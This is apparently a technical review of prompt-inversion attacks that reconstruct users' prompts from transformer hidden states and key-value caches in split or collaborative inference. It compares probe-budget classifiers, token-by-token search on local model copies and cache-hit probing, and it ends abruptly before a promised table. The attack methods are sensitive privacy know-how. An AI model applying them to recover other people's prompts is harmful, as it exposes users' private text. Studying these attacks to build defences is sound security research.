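# How query budget and layer depth affect the recovery of prompt tokens from transformer hidden states

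## What the attacker sees and what counts as a query

Prompt recovery, or prompt inversion, is the reconstruction of a user's prompt from the numbers a language model computed while processing it. Those numbers often leave the user's device or stay in storage after the model has answered. They may determine the prompt completely, even though a person can't read them as text. How much of the prompt an attacker recovers depends largely on the attacker's budget of queries, guesses or computation, and on how many of the model's layers the prompt had passed through when the attacker read the numbers.

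### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) uses the example "It is in the spirit". The tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, turns this phrase into five integers: 1026, 318, 287, 262 and 4437. GPT-2's vocabulary size, written |V|, is 50,257. An embedding table with one row per token then replaces each integer with a vector, which in this version of GPT-2 is a list of 1,280 numbers. These vectors hide little of the text, because anyone who has the table can look up which token each one belongs to.

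The five vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, 36 in this model. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same width, called a hidden state. After any layer, the example prompt is represented by five hidden states, or 6,400 numbers in total, and an observer can tell how many tokens the prompt had by counting the vectors. After the last layer, a linear step uses the hidden state at the last position to score every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks the next token from these scores.

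Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position i the layer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output for position i is a weighted sum of values,

oᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, over all j ≤ i,

where the weight aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d), d is the length of the key vectors, and the weights add up to 1. Another learned matrix and a small feed-forward network then process each position on its own. What matters most for an attacker is the limit j ≤ i. The sum covers the token's own position and the earlier ones, never the later ones, and this restriction is what "causal attention" means. Swap the fourth token of the example for another and the first three hidden states stay the same at every layer, while the fourth and fifth change.

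An attacker can therefore work from left to right. The first state depends only on the first token, so the attacker can identify that token, then search for the second given the first, and so on. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reduces a brute-force search for a prompt of N tokens from |V| to the power N candidates to |V| times N. For the five-token phrase, the number falls from 3 × 10²³ to roughly 251,000. The shortcut requires one-directional attention, so it does not apply to an encoder model such as Google's BERT, where each state also depends on the tokens to its right.

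### Where hidden states leave the user's hands

Large models do not fit on small machines. OPT-175B, for example, needs more than 350 GB of graphics-processor memory (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*). One solution is split inference, in which one machine runs the first layers and others run the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the user's device holds the embedding table and the first few layers, computes the hidden states and sends them to a server that runs the remaining layers. Those states are the only information the server's operator receives about the prompt. This arrangement has a reputation for privacy because the text itself never leaves the device.

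Qu and colleagues study a longer chain, in which volunteers pool their graphics cards and each hosts a run of consecutive layers. Petals, a platform from Hugging Face and Yandex Research, works this way. A dishonest participant's position in the chain determines the depth of the hidden states they receive. If four participants share an 80-layer model equally and the user is first, the second participant receives states after 20 layers and the last receives them after 60. Encrypting the connection does not stop either from reading the states, because the receiving machine needs the unencrypted values to continue the computation.

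An attacker may also get hidden states through safety auditing. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, note that researchers use the states of deep layers to detect factual errors, jailbreaks and backdoors, so a model's owner may give an outside auditor access to them. The auditor can do the agreed work faithfully and still keep a copy of the states for later. The detector determines which layer the auditor sees, because it needs states from the layer it was trained on.

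Serving systems also store hidden states or vectors computed from them. Generating a token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so serving systems save these in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them. Each key or value is a linear transformation of the vector that entered the attention step, and each cache entry belongs to one token. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) considers an infrastructure operator who can read a pool of offloaded caches. *CoMem* (2026) describes a system that stores the hidden states themselves from an intermediate layer and reuses them across queries.

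The exposure of these caches varies in practice. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow in the Cache* that operators almost always process, move and store them in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the service too much. They also report that even designs built around a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor, often push the cache outside the protected boundary. OpenAI's current documentation describes a stricter arrangement, in which the prompt cache holds key and value tensors, not tokens, and may keep them encrypted in storage local to the graphics processor. For recent models the minimum lifetime is 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours if the customer pays for it. Microsoft describes moving these tensors to such storage for up to 24 hours, and says it does not share prompt caches between Azure subscriptions. Encryption at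 rest protects against a thief who copies the storage, but does little against someone who controls the machine that decrypts the tensors for reuse.

Most work on prompt recovery assumes that the attacker gets clean, complete states, but other leaks reveal less. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) contrasts a participant in collaborative inference, who receives the activations of the request being processed, with observers who get only partial, noisy views of state left over from an earlier private turn.

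### Three kinds of budget

The meaning of "query" varies across this literature because each attack measures its effort in its own unit, and only some of those units involve the victim's system.

The probe budget is the number of known tokens the attacker sends through the live system to collect labelled hidden states. Someone who hosts a server in a Petals-style network can also join as an ordinary user, submit chosen text and record the states that arrive at their own server, so they know which token produced each state. Luo, Yu and Xiao define the query budget the same way, as the maximum total number of tokens across all queries, which matches how commercial providers charge. Their smallest budget includes each vocabulary entry once, which is 50,257 tokens for GPT-2. The attacker only needs to probe once, because the labelled states can be used against every later prompt as long as the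 model and the layer stay the same.

A guess budget is the number of candidate tokens the attacker may try at each position. In the procedure of Thomas and colleagues, the attacker appends a candidate to the part of the prompt already recovered, runs the result through a private copy of the model up to the layer in question, and compares the new hidden state with the observed one. The victim's system is not involved. The maximum budget is the size of the vocabulary, which Dong and colleagues list as 32,000 tokens for Llama-2-7B, 128,000 for Llama-3-8B and 151,643 for Qwen2.5-7B.

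An attacker who cannot read the states must send live requests to test guesses. In the shared-cache attack that *CachePrune* (2026) describes, the attacker acts as a normal client, submits a prompt containing a suspected piece of text, and watches for signs that the service reused a cached computation, which would mean that someone else had already sent the same text. OpenAI's documentation calls this cache-hit probing and recommends separate cache keys for separate customers as a precaution.

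The step budget applies to attacks that fit an input by gradient descent. In each step, the attacker runs a trial input through the layers, measures how far the resulting states are from the observed ones, and adjusts the input to reduce the gap. The attacker does this entirely on their own hardware. Fan and colleagues allow 2,000 steps, and Dong and colleagues allow 50,000 by default. Steps are hard to compare with guesses, because a step typically processes the whole prompt forwards and backwards, while a guess tests one token at one position. At 2,000 guesses per position, a 100-token prompt requires 200,000 candidate evaluations.

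A provider can count, bill and cap anything that passes through its service, but not work done on someone else's graphics card, where the limits are time and electricity.

### What the attacker knows

Which budget an attacker can use depends mostly on whether the attacker has the weights of the model that produced the hidden states. With the weights (the white-box setting), the attacker can test guesses or take gradient steps locally. Without them (the black-box setting), the attacker normally has to learn how states relate to tokens from probes.

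Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box, and researchers define it differently. Qu and colleagues use the term for personalised models, where the user has fine-tuned a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each participant knows the public weights and the additional weights for its own layers, but not those for anyone else's. Luo, Shao and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the foundation model's weights and the stored cache but cannot observe the computation as it runs. Many others would call this white-box.

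In the black-box setting of Luo, Yu and Xiao, the attacker knows only the client and server modules it hosts, but these include the tokenizer, the embedding table and some of the layers. Their test system follows Petals, which Dong and colleagues cite as a white-box case, arguing that a Petals server must know all the weights to choose which layers to host. If they are right, a real participant could do more than black-box experiments in this setting suggest. Qu and colleagues also expect white-box access to be the usual case in collaborative inference, because collaborative inference runs mainly on openly available models.

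Recovery depends on how many hidden states the attacker holds, as well as on the weights. A server in split inference receives the states at every position, because the next layer's attention needs all of them. For a prompt of N tokens, that means N vectors, each computed from the prompt up to a different token. An attacker with single-state access holds one vector, usually the one at the last position. Under causal attention, that vector depends on the whole prompt, and Luo, Yu and Xiao remark that it can be treated as an embedding of the entire sequence up to that point. The attacker then has to extract N tokens from one vector of fixed width, without separate evidence for each position. This is a much harder problem, so an attack's success with all-position access is little evidence that it would work with a single state.

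### How to score a reconstruction

An attack on the hypothetical prompt "Transfer 900 dollars to Maria on Friday" might return "Transfer 400 dollars on Friday to Maria". If we count each word or number as one token for simplicity, both have seven tokens.

| Metric | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction accuracy | Share of positions with the right token: 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Exact match | Share of prompts without any error: 0 of 1 | 0% |
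| Token F1 | Overlap in any order: 6 of 7 tokens on each side | 86% |
| ROUGE-L | Longest run of tokens in the same order, gaps allowed: 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Semantic similarity | Cosine between embeddings of the two sentences | High; the value depends on the embedding model |

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct, and recall is the share of original tokens that appear in the reconstruction. Here both are 6/7, so F1 is also 6/7. Yi and colleagues use a related measure, the share of a cache block's tokens that the attacker recovers as an unordered bag, which would also be 6/7 in this example.

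The reconstruction gets the amount of money wrong, and semantic similarity is the score least likely to reflect that error. Luo, Yu and Xiao warn that a reconstruction can resemble the original in meaning while getting the names and dates wrong. Similarity scores from different papers also aren't on the same scale, because the papers use different embedding models. Reconstruction accuracy has the opposite weakness, as it gives no credit for "Maria" and "Friday" when they swap places. Luo, Yu and Xiao consider an accuracy above 40% enough for a plausible reconstruction, since the key concepts are usually readable at that level.

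Exact match is the strictest of these scores, and it falls quickly as prompts get longer. If an attack gets each token right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it recovers a 50-token prompt perfectly in about 61% of cases and a 500-token prompt in fewer than 1%. An attack can therefore score low on exact match for long prompts even when it recovers nearly all the text.

### Layer numbers that do not match

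Layer depth is the number of transformer layers the prompt has passed through before the attacker reads the hidden states. Papers report it in several notations. The table shows how four of them label the same hidden states after five layers.

| Source | Label | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Layer 5 | The layer whose output the attacker reads |
| Dong and colleagues | Layer 5 | The output of the first five layers |
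| Fan and colleagues | Q₁ = 5 | The number of layers on the user's device |
| Luo, Yu and Xiao | Layer 6 | The first layer the attacker hosts |

In Luo, Yu and Xiao's notation, an attack on layer 1 would start from the token embeddings and be trivial, so their experiments begin at layer 2. Luo, Shao and colleagues call the first layer "Layer 0". A layer computes the keys and values in its cache from its input, not its output, so their Layer 0 cache comes directly from the token embeddings, at a depth of zero.

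An offset of one layer matters most near the bottom of the stack, where it can be the difference between a table lookup and a real attack. Further up, the total number of layers matters more, because depth 16 is the end of the small Llama-3.2 model that Luo, Yu and Xiao test but the midpoint of Llama-3-8B.

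## Training a token classifier on labelled probe queries

An attacker without a model's weights can train a classifier on the labelled hidden states that probe queries return. Luo, Yu and Xiao designed three such attacks and measured how their accuracy changes with probe budget and layer depth. They ran the attacks on a private copy of the Petals network because they found the public one slow and unstable. The largest model they attacked was Microsoft's Phi-3.5, with 3.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The others were Meta's Llama-3.2 (16 layers), GPT-2 (36) and BERT (24).

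Their layer numbers are one higher than the depth, and their label L stands for the states after the final layer, which is depth 32 in Phi-3.5.

### Why states cluster by token

Each state depends on earlier tokens as well as its own, but a test by Luo and colleagues suggests that its own token has a much larger effect after the first layer, so a classifier may be able to identify that token from a single state. They passed "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the same sentence with "cat" instead of "dog" through the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2, then added up the absolute differences between the two states at each position. The total was large at the fourth position, where the words differ, and small at positions five to eight, although the states there also depend on the fourth word.

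They therefore write the state at position i as

eᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where tᵢ is the token at that position, g(tᵢ) is the token's own contribution, and ε is a much smaller shift that comes from the preceding text. This is a simplification, because in a real transformer the effect of the context also depends on the current token. But it makes a prediction that is easy to check: states for the same token should lie close together wherever the token appears.

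Luo and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through Llama-3.2 and collected the states for "the", "and", "one" and "which" at depths 6 and 16. They projected these states onto the two directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA). Each token formed its own cluster, and changing the context moved a token's state only slightly within its cluster.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) compares 849 states from 50 words in 17 prompt templates and finds that they cluster tightly by word but not by template. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that BERT's states largely identify their own tokens at every layer. The states also carry some information about context, though less than about the token itself. A decoder could recover neighbouring tokens from the same state, but less often for more distant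 neighbours and at greater depth.

### Probing with text that resembles the victim's

Recovering prompts is easiest when the attacker can send unlimited probe queries and has text from the same source as the victim's prompts. Luo and colleagues train a six-layer neural network that takes one hidden state and scores every token in the vocabulary. To reconstruct a prompt, the attacker feeds in its hidden states one at a time and takes the top-scoring token for each.

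Earlier inversion methods give the whole sequence of states to a transformer that writes the prompt from left to right, so one wrong word can cause errors in the words after it. Luo and colleagues trained three such transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, and gave each the same prompt with the first three words already correct. The next word should have been "photo". One model wrote "picture" and went on to "Story", while another wrote "book" and ended with "at the University". A classifier that reads each state separately can't spread errors from one word to the next, and the length of the prompt doesn't affect it.

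When the classifier was trained on text that matched the prompts, the attack exceeded 90% reconstruction accuracy at every depth tested in all four models. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it recovered 99.7% of tokens from GPT-2 at depth 1, 99.1% at depth 19 and 94.2% at depth 36. For BERT, it recovered 99.6% at depth 1, 99.2% at depth 13 and 95.5% at depth 24. Two hundred examples of each token were enough to train a good classifier.

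The errors at the last layer can still matter. In the published examples, the classifier often picks a word with a related meaning. In the text recovered from Llama-3.2's final states, a newspaper's "correspondent" became its "journalist", and Michael Jordan, described in the original as the first billionaire basketball player, became a millionaire. The Phi-3.5 reconstruction of the Jordan passage changed the Charlotte Bobcats to "Bobcars".

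### Covering tokens that the attacker's text lacks

A classifier is less accurate when the attacker trains it on text unlike the prompts being recovered. At depth 32 in GPT-2, a classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on Wikipedia reached 98% on Wikipedia text but only 61% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset. They attribute the drop to the roughly 25% of SQuAD tokens that were missing from the training text, since a classifier can't learn to output a token it has never seen. But the drop is 37 points, so missing tokens probably explain only part of it. Familiar tokens were probably also harder to recognise in unfamiliar contexts.

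For each missing token, the attacker can build 256 synthetic probes, which are random token sequences of varying length that end with that token. This varies both the text before the token and its position, and both affect the hidden state. Luo and colleagues placed "which" at position 100 after 200 different stretches of text, then at 200 random positions in one fixed text. In GPT-2 at depth 1, changing the position moved the state along the main directions of variation, while changing the text moved it along minor ones. The researchers had considered asking GPT-4o to write natural sentences with a given token at a given position, but it split the token or put it in the wrong place.

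Adding the synthetic probes typically raised accuracy by about 30 points. The table shows results with training text from WikiText-2 and test prompts from a separate dataset, PrivatePrompts.

| Model | Depth 1 | Middle depth | Last depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 97% | 84% (depth 17) | 81% (depth 32) |
| Llama-3.2 | 92% | 89% (depth 9) | 81% (depth 16) |
| GPT-2 | 93% | 91% (depth 19) | 84% (depth 36) |
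| BERT | 98% | 96% (depth 13) | 86% (depth 24) |

Two existing methods did far worse on the same test. The transformer baseline recovered between 11% and 20% of tokens, and Vec2Text, which reconstructs a text by repeatedly correcting a draft, recovered between 11% and 34%. However, half of the classifier results in the table are below the abstract's 90% figure for the two attacks with unlimited probes.

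### Starting with one probe per token

The first two attacks need millions of probe tokens, but the third works with a small budget and without any text that resembles the victim's. The attacker repeats every entry in the vocabulary the same number of times, shuffles the result and sends it through the system. Phi-3.5's vocabulary has 32,064 entries, so the smallest budget for that model is 32,064 tokens. The labelled states that come back serve as reference points, which Luo and colleagues call anchors.

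**Nearest neighbour.** For each intercepted state e and each token j, the attacker computes the average distance to that token's anchors,

dⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ ‖e − a‖, over the nⱼ anchors a of token j,

and picks the token with the smallest average. With one anchor per token, this is just the distance to a single example. Such guesses are often wrong, so the attacker keeps only the confident ones. To measure confidence, the attacker takes the k nearest tokens, converts their distances into shares pⱼ that add up to 1, with nearer tokens receiving larger shares, and computes the entropy

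H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

H is close to zero when one token is much nearer than the rest. The attack accepts a guess if H is below 0.05. This threshold is strict, since with only two candidate tokens, the leading one would need a share of just over 99% (using natural logarithms). Every accepted state becomes a new anchor for its token.

The attacker trains a classifier on the enlarged set of anchors and applies it to the states that are still unlabelled. The classifier can help where the nearest-neighbour search fails because it can learn the shape of the clusters, which are often stretched and may overlap. Average distance works best for round clusters. Luo and colleagues add a large penalty during training to limit overfitting, because there are few examples. The attacker again accepts only confident predictions, adds them to the anchors and can repeat the process.

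Beam search fills the positions that are still blank. At each one, an ordinary language model such as GPT-2 scores how well the five most likely candidates from the earlier phases fit the text. The search moves from left to right and keeps the six best partial sentences. If the correct token is not among the five candidates, this phase can't recover it.

The list of candidates includes the correct token less often as depth increases. In GPT-2, with one probe per token on WikiText-2, the correct token was among the five nearest in 88% of cases at depth 1, 57% at depth 9, 40% at depth 19 and 18% at depth 29. Extending the list to the ten nearest tokens raised the figure at depth 29 to only 21%.

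### Accuracy by budget and depth

Luo and colleagues tested budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 probes per vocabulary entry. The table shows the results for 1 and 16 probes with Phi-3.5 on WikiText-2. Going from 1 to 16 doubles the budget four times, so the average gain per doubling is a quarter of the total gain.

| Depth | 1 probe per token | 16 probes per token | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
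| 1 | 92% | 100% | 2 points |
| 17 | 40% | 60% | 5 points |
| 32 | 14% | 31% | About 4 points |

At depth 1, recovery is already so high that a larger budget can improve it only slightly. The gains at depths 17 and 32 are similar in points but start from very different levels, so each doubling of the budget removes about 10% of the remaining errors at depth 17 and about 5% at depth 32. Within this range, depth matters more than budget, since 16 probes per token at depth 32 recover fewer tokens than one probe per token at depth 17.

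At the last layer, the accuracy of the limited-budget attack is below 50% for every result in the grid, although the abstract describes it as "typically above 50%". With 16 probes per token, the Phi-3.5 result at that layer is also below the 40% that the researchers consider enough for a plausible reconstruction.

At accuracies in this range, how much a reconstruction reveals depends on which words the attack recovers. One SQuAD prompt asks when the word "Slavs" appeared in the national anthem of Yugoslavia. From GPT-2's states at depth 1, with one probe per token, the attack confused "the" with "and" and "of" with "for" but got every content word right. At depth 36, with the same budget, it recovered almost nothing after the opening "When". With 16 probes per token, the reconstruction at depth 36 still contained many wrong tokens, but a reader could guess the topic from "Slavs", "national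 anthem", "Federal Republic" and "Yugoslavia". The study's other examples at the last layer are often harder to read, so this prompt may be a favourable case for the attacker.

An ablation on GPT-2 shows how much each phase contributes. It used a budget of eight probes per token, or about 402,000 tokens, and test text from WikiText-2.

| Depth | Nearest neighbour only | With classifier | With beam search |
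|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| 19 | 60.9% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| 28 | 24.6% | 51.7% | 58.6% |
| 36 | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20.3% |

The classifier adds most at depth 28, where it more than doubles the accuracy. The clusters there seem to overlap too much for a simple distance rule but not for a curved boundary. Beam search also helps most at that depth, adding 7 points. It depends on having a reasonably complete sentence, and too little of the sentence is recovered at depth 36. Results at the last layer were about the same on SQuAD 2.0 (21%) and higher on text-to-image prompts from Midjourney (31%).

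The exact percentages should be read with some caution. In a separate comparison on Phi-3.5 and WikiText-2, Luo and colleagues report 95%, 76% and 39% for the limited-budget attack at depths 1, 17 and 32. No single budget in the grid would produce these numbers, because the first lies between the results for 1 and 16 probes per token and the other two exceed the results for 16. Some other condition must differ between the two experiments, and its effect at depth 17 is nearly as large as that of a 16-fold increase in the budget.

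### What the probes cost

Luo and colleagues priced each attack by applying the December 2024 rates for two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, to the number of tokens it requires. The prices are only for comparison, because customers of those services don't receive hidden states. The last column shows the accuracy at depth 32 in Phi-3.5.

| Probes | Tokens | Gemini 1.5 Pro price | GPT-4o price | Accuracy at depth 32 |
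|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 per vocabulary entry | 32,064 | $0.04 | $0.08 | 14% |
| Random, 16 per vocabulary entry | 513,024 | $0.64 | $1.28 | 31% |
| Text that matches the target | 2,396,963 | $3.00 | $5.99 | Over 90% |
| Other text plus synthetic sequences | 73,152,443 | $91.44 | $182.88 | 81% (PrivatePrompts) |

The most expensive attack costs less than $200, and the attacker pays only once for each model and layer, so the price would rarely stop a determined attacker. A token cap or a slow network could be a bigger obstacle, since sending 73 million tokens through a high-latency volunteer network would take a long time.

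The table also shows that the kind of probe can matter more than the number. The attack with matching text uses about 75 tokens per vocabulary entry on average, only 4.7 times as many as the largest random budget, or a little over two doublings. If each doubling kept adding about 4 points, accuracy at depth 32 would rise from 31% to roughly 40%, but with matching text it is above 90%.

Two differences probably account for most of this. Matching text shows each token in realistic contexts, and it includes more examples of common tokens. "The" appears tens of thousands of times in 2.4 million tokens of English, while random probes include it only as often as a rare fragment of a foreign word. Reconstruction accuracy counts every occurrence, so a classifier that recovers the common tokens well gets a high score. The study does not separate these two effects, but an attacker could do so by sending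 random sequences in which each token appears as often as it does in English.

### Why accuracy falls with depth

Luo and colleagues attribute the fall in recovery with depth to changes in the clusters. In their PCA plots, the clusters for different tokens are far apart in the early layers, then spread and begin to overlap. Overlap hurts the nearest-neighbour search most, because a state near the edge of its cluster may lie closer to another token's anchor. The clusters spread less in BERT, and the researchers suggest that this is because training it to predict masked words favours keeping tokens distinct. Their test of a noise defence is consistent with this explanation: adding noise to the token embeddings blurred the clusters and reduced the matching-text attack to about 5%.

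The plots exaggerate the overlap, however, because they show only two dimensions, while a state in Phi-3.5 has 3,072. Clusters that overlap in a plot can still be separate in the dimensions it leaves out. A classifier with enough examples can find those dimensions, which is how Luo and colleagues explain the accuracy above 90% at the last layer. The deep states still identify their tokens, but the attacker needs more and better examples to recover them.

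Random probes also become less useful with depth because the states they produce, which look much like those from real text at shallow depths, become less similar to them. Context shapes each state more as it passes through more layers, and a random string of tokens is a very unusual context. As a result, anchors at deeper layers are in the wrong place for real text.

In one reconstruction from GPT-2's last layer, with 16 probes per token, the original text is a passage about a judo instructor, but "JFK" replaces most of the commas and "Used" replaces several full stops. This consistency suggests that the comma states still lay close together but that the nearest labelled examples belonged to another token, since scattered states should have produced many different words. Such errors are easier to undo than random ones, because a human reader could work out what "JFK" stands for and correct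 every instance at once. This is only one example, and other parts of the same output have no such pattern.

Another experiment in the study suggests that what the states represent changes with depth. Luo and colleagues applied the model's final linear layer, which normally scores the next token, to Phi-3.5's states at several depths. It identified the current token at most 0.7% of the time at any depth. Its accuracy for the next token of the prompt rose from 0.7% at depth 1 to 24% at depth 25 and 44% at depth 32, where the limited-budget attack reached 39%. An attacker who hosts the last part of the model and has this linear layer can therefore recover much of the text without any probes. Most participants in a network like Petals don't have both the layer and the states it needs.

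Luo and colleagues also expect models with more layers to preserve the clusters better, which would make larger models easier to attack. This is a conjecture, and their results show no clear trend. In the PrivatePrompts test, last-layer accuracy was 81% for the model with 16 layers, 86% for the one with 24, 81% for the one with 32 and 84% for the one with 36. The four models also differ in width, vocabulary and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of layer count. A proper test would use several sizes from one model family, with the same tokenizer and probes.

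### What the probe budget leaves out

The probe budget counts only the text that the attacker sends, but the limited-budget attack also trains on victims' states that it labels with confidence. Intercepted traffic therefore adds training examples without using any of the probe budget. For example, an attacker on Phi-3.5 might send one probe per token, or 32,064 probes, and then intercept 100,000 states from other users. If the attack labels 40% of those states with confidence, it gains 40,000 examples, more than the probes provided. Unlike the random probes, these examples come from real prompts.

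This makes the results in the grid harder to apply to other settings. Two participants with the same probe budget could get quite different accuracy if one sees a single short prompt and the other watches a busy server for a week, because the second has far more to add to the anchors. But more traffic does not guarantee a better result, because the attack also adds its confident mistakes to the anchors. That risk is greatest in the last layers, where the nearest-neighbour search is usually wrong.

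The query budget also leaves out the computing power needed to train the classifiers. Hidden states from different depths have different distributions, so the attacker needs a separate classifier for each layer. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trains linear probes, the simplest kind of classifier, to predict nearby tokens from the states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each probe covers one layer and one relative position, and takes six to eight hours to train on a workstation graphics card. An attacker in a fixed place in the chain needs only one classifier, so the computing power required is modest.

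The query budget also stops limiting an attacker who has a copy of the early layers, because the attacker can then produce labelled states locally. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They fine-tuned the model, as a victim might, and gave the attacker the original public layers. The attacker fitted a decoder on 32 passages of 32 tokens each, or 1,024 tokens, about 2% of the vocabulary size. Using this decoder and a search over 32 candidates per position, checked on the local copy, the attacker recovered 94.2% of tokens at depth 6. With the victim's fine-tuned layers, the attacker recovered 94.8%, so the fine-tuning offered almost no protection.

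Such a small training set can work because the decoder predicts the token's embedding vector from the hidden state instead of treating each token as a separate class. The decoder is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The attacker then looks up tokens with similar embeddings, which can include tokens that never appeared in the training passages. Luo and colleagues treat one probe per vocabulary entry as the minimum because a smaller budget would leave some tokens without an anchor. The regression shows that this minimum is a requirement of their method, not of token recovery in general. Their black-box attacker also has the embedding table and could try the same approach with a few thousand live probes, but without the candidate search, which requires the weights of the early layers.

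### A much lower score on Qwen3-8B

Fan and colleagues obtained a far weaker result when they ran the classifier attack on Qwen3-8B, a larger model than any in the original study. They used the hidden states after five layers for AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general questions and instructions averaging 36 tokens. The attack scored 43 out of 100, measured as the mean of token precision and recall, whereas Luo and colleagues had reported more than 90% at every depth they tested. The states still held enough information to recover almost all the tokens, since Fan and colleagues' own attack, which fits an input by gradient descent, scored over 99 on the same model, dataset and depth.

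Depth is also an unlikely explanation. In GPT-2, the classifier still recovered 99% of tokens after 19 layers, and five layers is early in any of these models.

The training text is the first thing to suspect. In the original study, the same kind of classifier fell from 98% to 61% when the text changed from Wikipedia to SQuAD, and the synthetic sequences were used to correct this. Fan and colleagues describe the attack as a surrogate model that predicts the token for a given state, which matches the version without those sequences. If they trained it on text that differs from AlpacaEval, one would expect a large drop. Training on AlpacaEval itself would not have solved the problem, because its 805 prompts contain only about 29,000 tokens in total.

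A larger vocabulary makes it harder to collect enough examples of each token. Qwen3 has roughly 150,000 tokens, nearly five times as many as Phi-3.5. At 200 examples per token, the attacker would need about 30 million probe tokens for Qwen3, compared with 6.4 million for Phi-3.5. The same amount of training text leaves many more Qwen3 tokens with few examples or none.

Politis and Pappas applied one linear decoder, this time without the candidate search, to GPT-2 at depth 6 and varied only the test text. It recovered 63% of tokens from WikiText-2, 65% from source code and 100% from synthetic clinical notes that followed fixed templates. The code result is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the most common token would get 20% of the code right, compared with 3% of WikiText-2. Changing the text alone moved the score by up to 37 points, which makes the gap between 43 and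 90 less surprising.

The difference in metrics probably explains little. Unlike reconstruction accuracy, precision and recall can count a misplaced token as correct, which would raise the score on Qwen3-8B. The score could instead be lower if the calculation counts each distinct token only once, because common words, which a classifier usually learns best, would then count for less.

Qwen3-8B's states may also cluster less neatly than those of the four smaller models. Training the classifier on Qwen3-8B with 200 natural examples of every token that occurs in AlpacaEval could distinguish between the explanations. If accuracy rose above 90%, the missing examples would explain the low accuracy. If it stayed near 43%, the claim that a state mostly reflects its own token would need a new test on larger models.

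## Testing candidate tokens on a local copy of the model

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the hidden state that any text would produce, so they don't need labelled examples. They can try one token after another until the computed state matches the observed one. Unlike the classifier attacks, this search works almost equally well at every depth researchers have tested.

### The search, one position at a time

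The attacker works from left to right and tests each candidate after the tokens already recovered.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the search with a vocabulary of three letters, a, b and c, and the prompt "ab". The attacker computes the states for "a", "b" and "c" and finds that "a" matches the first observed state. The attacker then computes the states for "aa", "ab" and "ac" and finds that "ab" matches the second. This takes at most six tests, compared with nine for trying every two-letter prompt.

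The reduction in tests is far larger for real prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000⁵⁰ (about 2 × 10²⁵⁵) possible 50-token prompts. Because causal attention lets the attacker confirm one token at a time, the search takes at most 50 × 128,000 = 6.4 million tests, and about half that on average if the attacker tries tokens in random order.

These totals assume that only one token matches at each position. Thomas and colleagues point out that if M tokens matched on average, the number of possible prompts would grow as M to the power N, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt. With two matches per position, a 50-token prompt would leave about 10¹⁵ possibilities.

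### Trying likely tokens first

Thomas and colleagues reduce the number of tests by trying the most likely tokens first. They use a language model to rank every token by how likely it is to follow the text recovered so far, and the attacker tests tokens in that order. In their experiments, they used the model under attack for the ranking.

This lowers the average number of guesses per token from |V|/2 to about 100. For Gemma 2, a Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000, that is nearly a 1,300-fold reduction. For Llama 3.1, whose vocabulary is half as large, 100 guesses would be about a 640-fold reduction. The 50-token prompt from the example above would require about 5,000 tests instead of 3.2 million.

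Caching reduces the computation each test needs. All candidates at a position follow the same text, so the attacker computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them for every candidate. On ten prompts, this made the attack 15 to 30 times faster. With both improvements, Thomas and colleagues typically recovered a 50-token prompt in about two minutes, down from many hours.

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo and colleagues apply the same search to stored key-value caches, comparing keys and values instead of hidden states. They also consider a more direct attack: reversing the matrix multiplication that produced the keys. This fails on newer models such as Llama 3, where the multiplication reduces the number of dimensions and so has no unique inverse. The search avoids this problem because it only runs the model forwards.

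### When to accept a match

The attacker can't require an exact match, because two runs of the same model on the same text can produce slightly different hidden states. A floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, and a GPU's parallel threads don't always add the numbers in the same order. Differences in hardware and software settings add to the discrepancy.

Thomas and colleagues therefore measure the L1 distance between two states, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. The attacker accepts the first candidate whose distance is below a threshold. If no token in the vocabulary passes, the attacker takes the closest one.

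They tuned the threshold for each layer on 50 prompts and tested the attack on 1,000 others, each cut to at most 50 tokens. The prompts came from web pages collected after the models' training cutoff, so the ranking model could not have memorised them. The table shows the share of prompts recovered without error.

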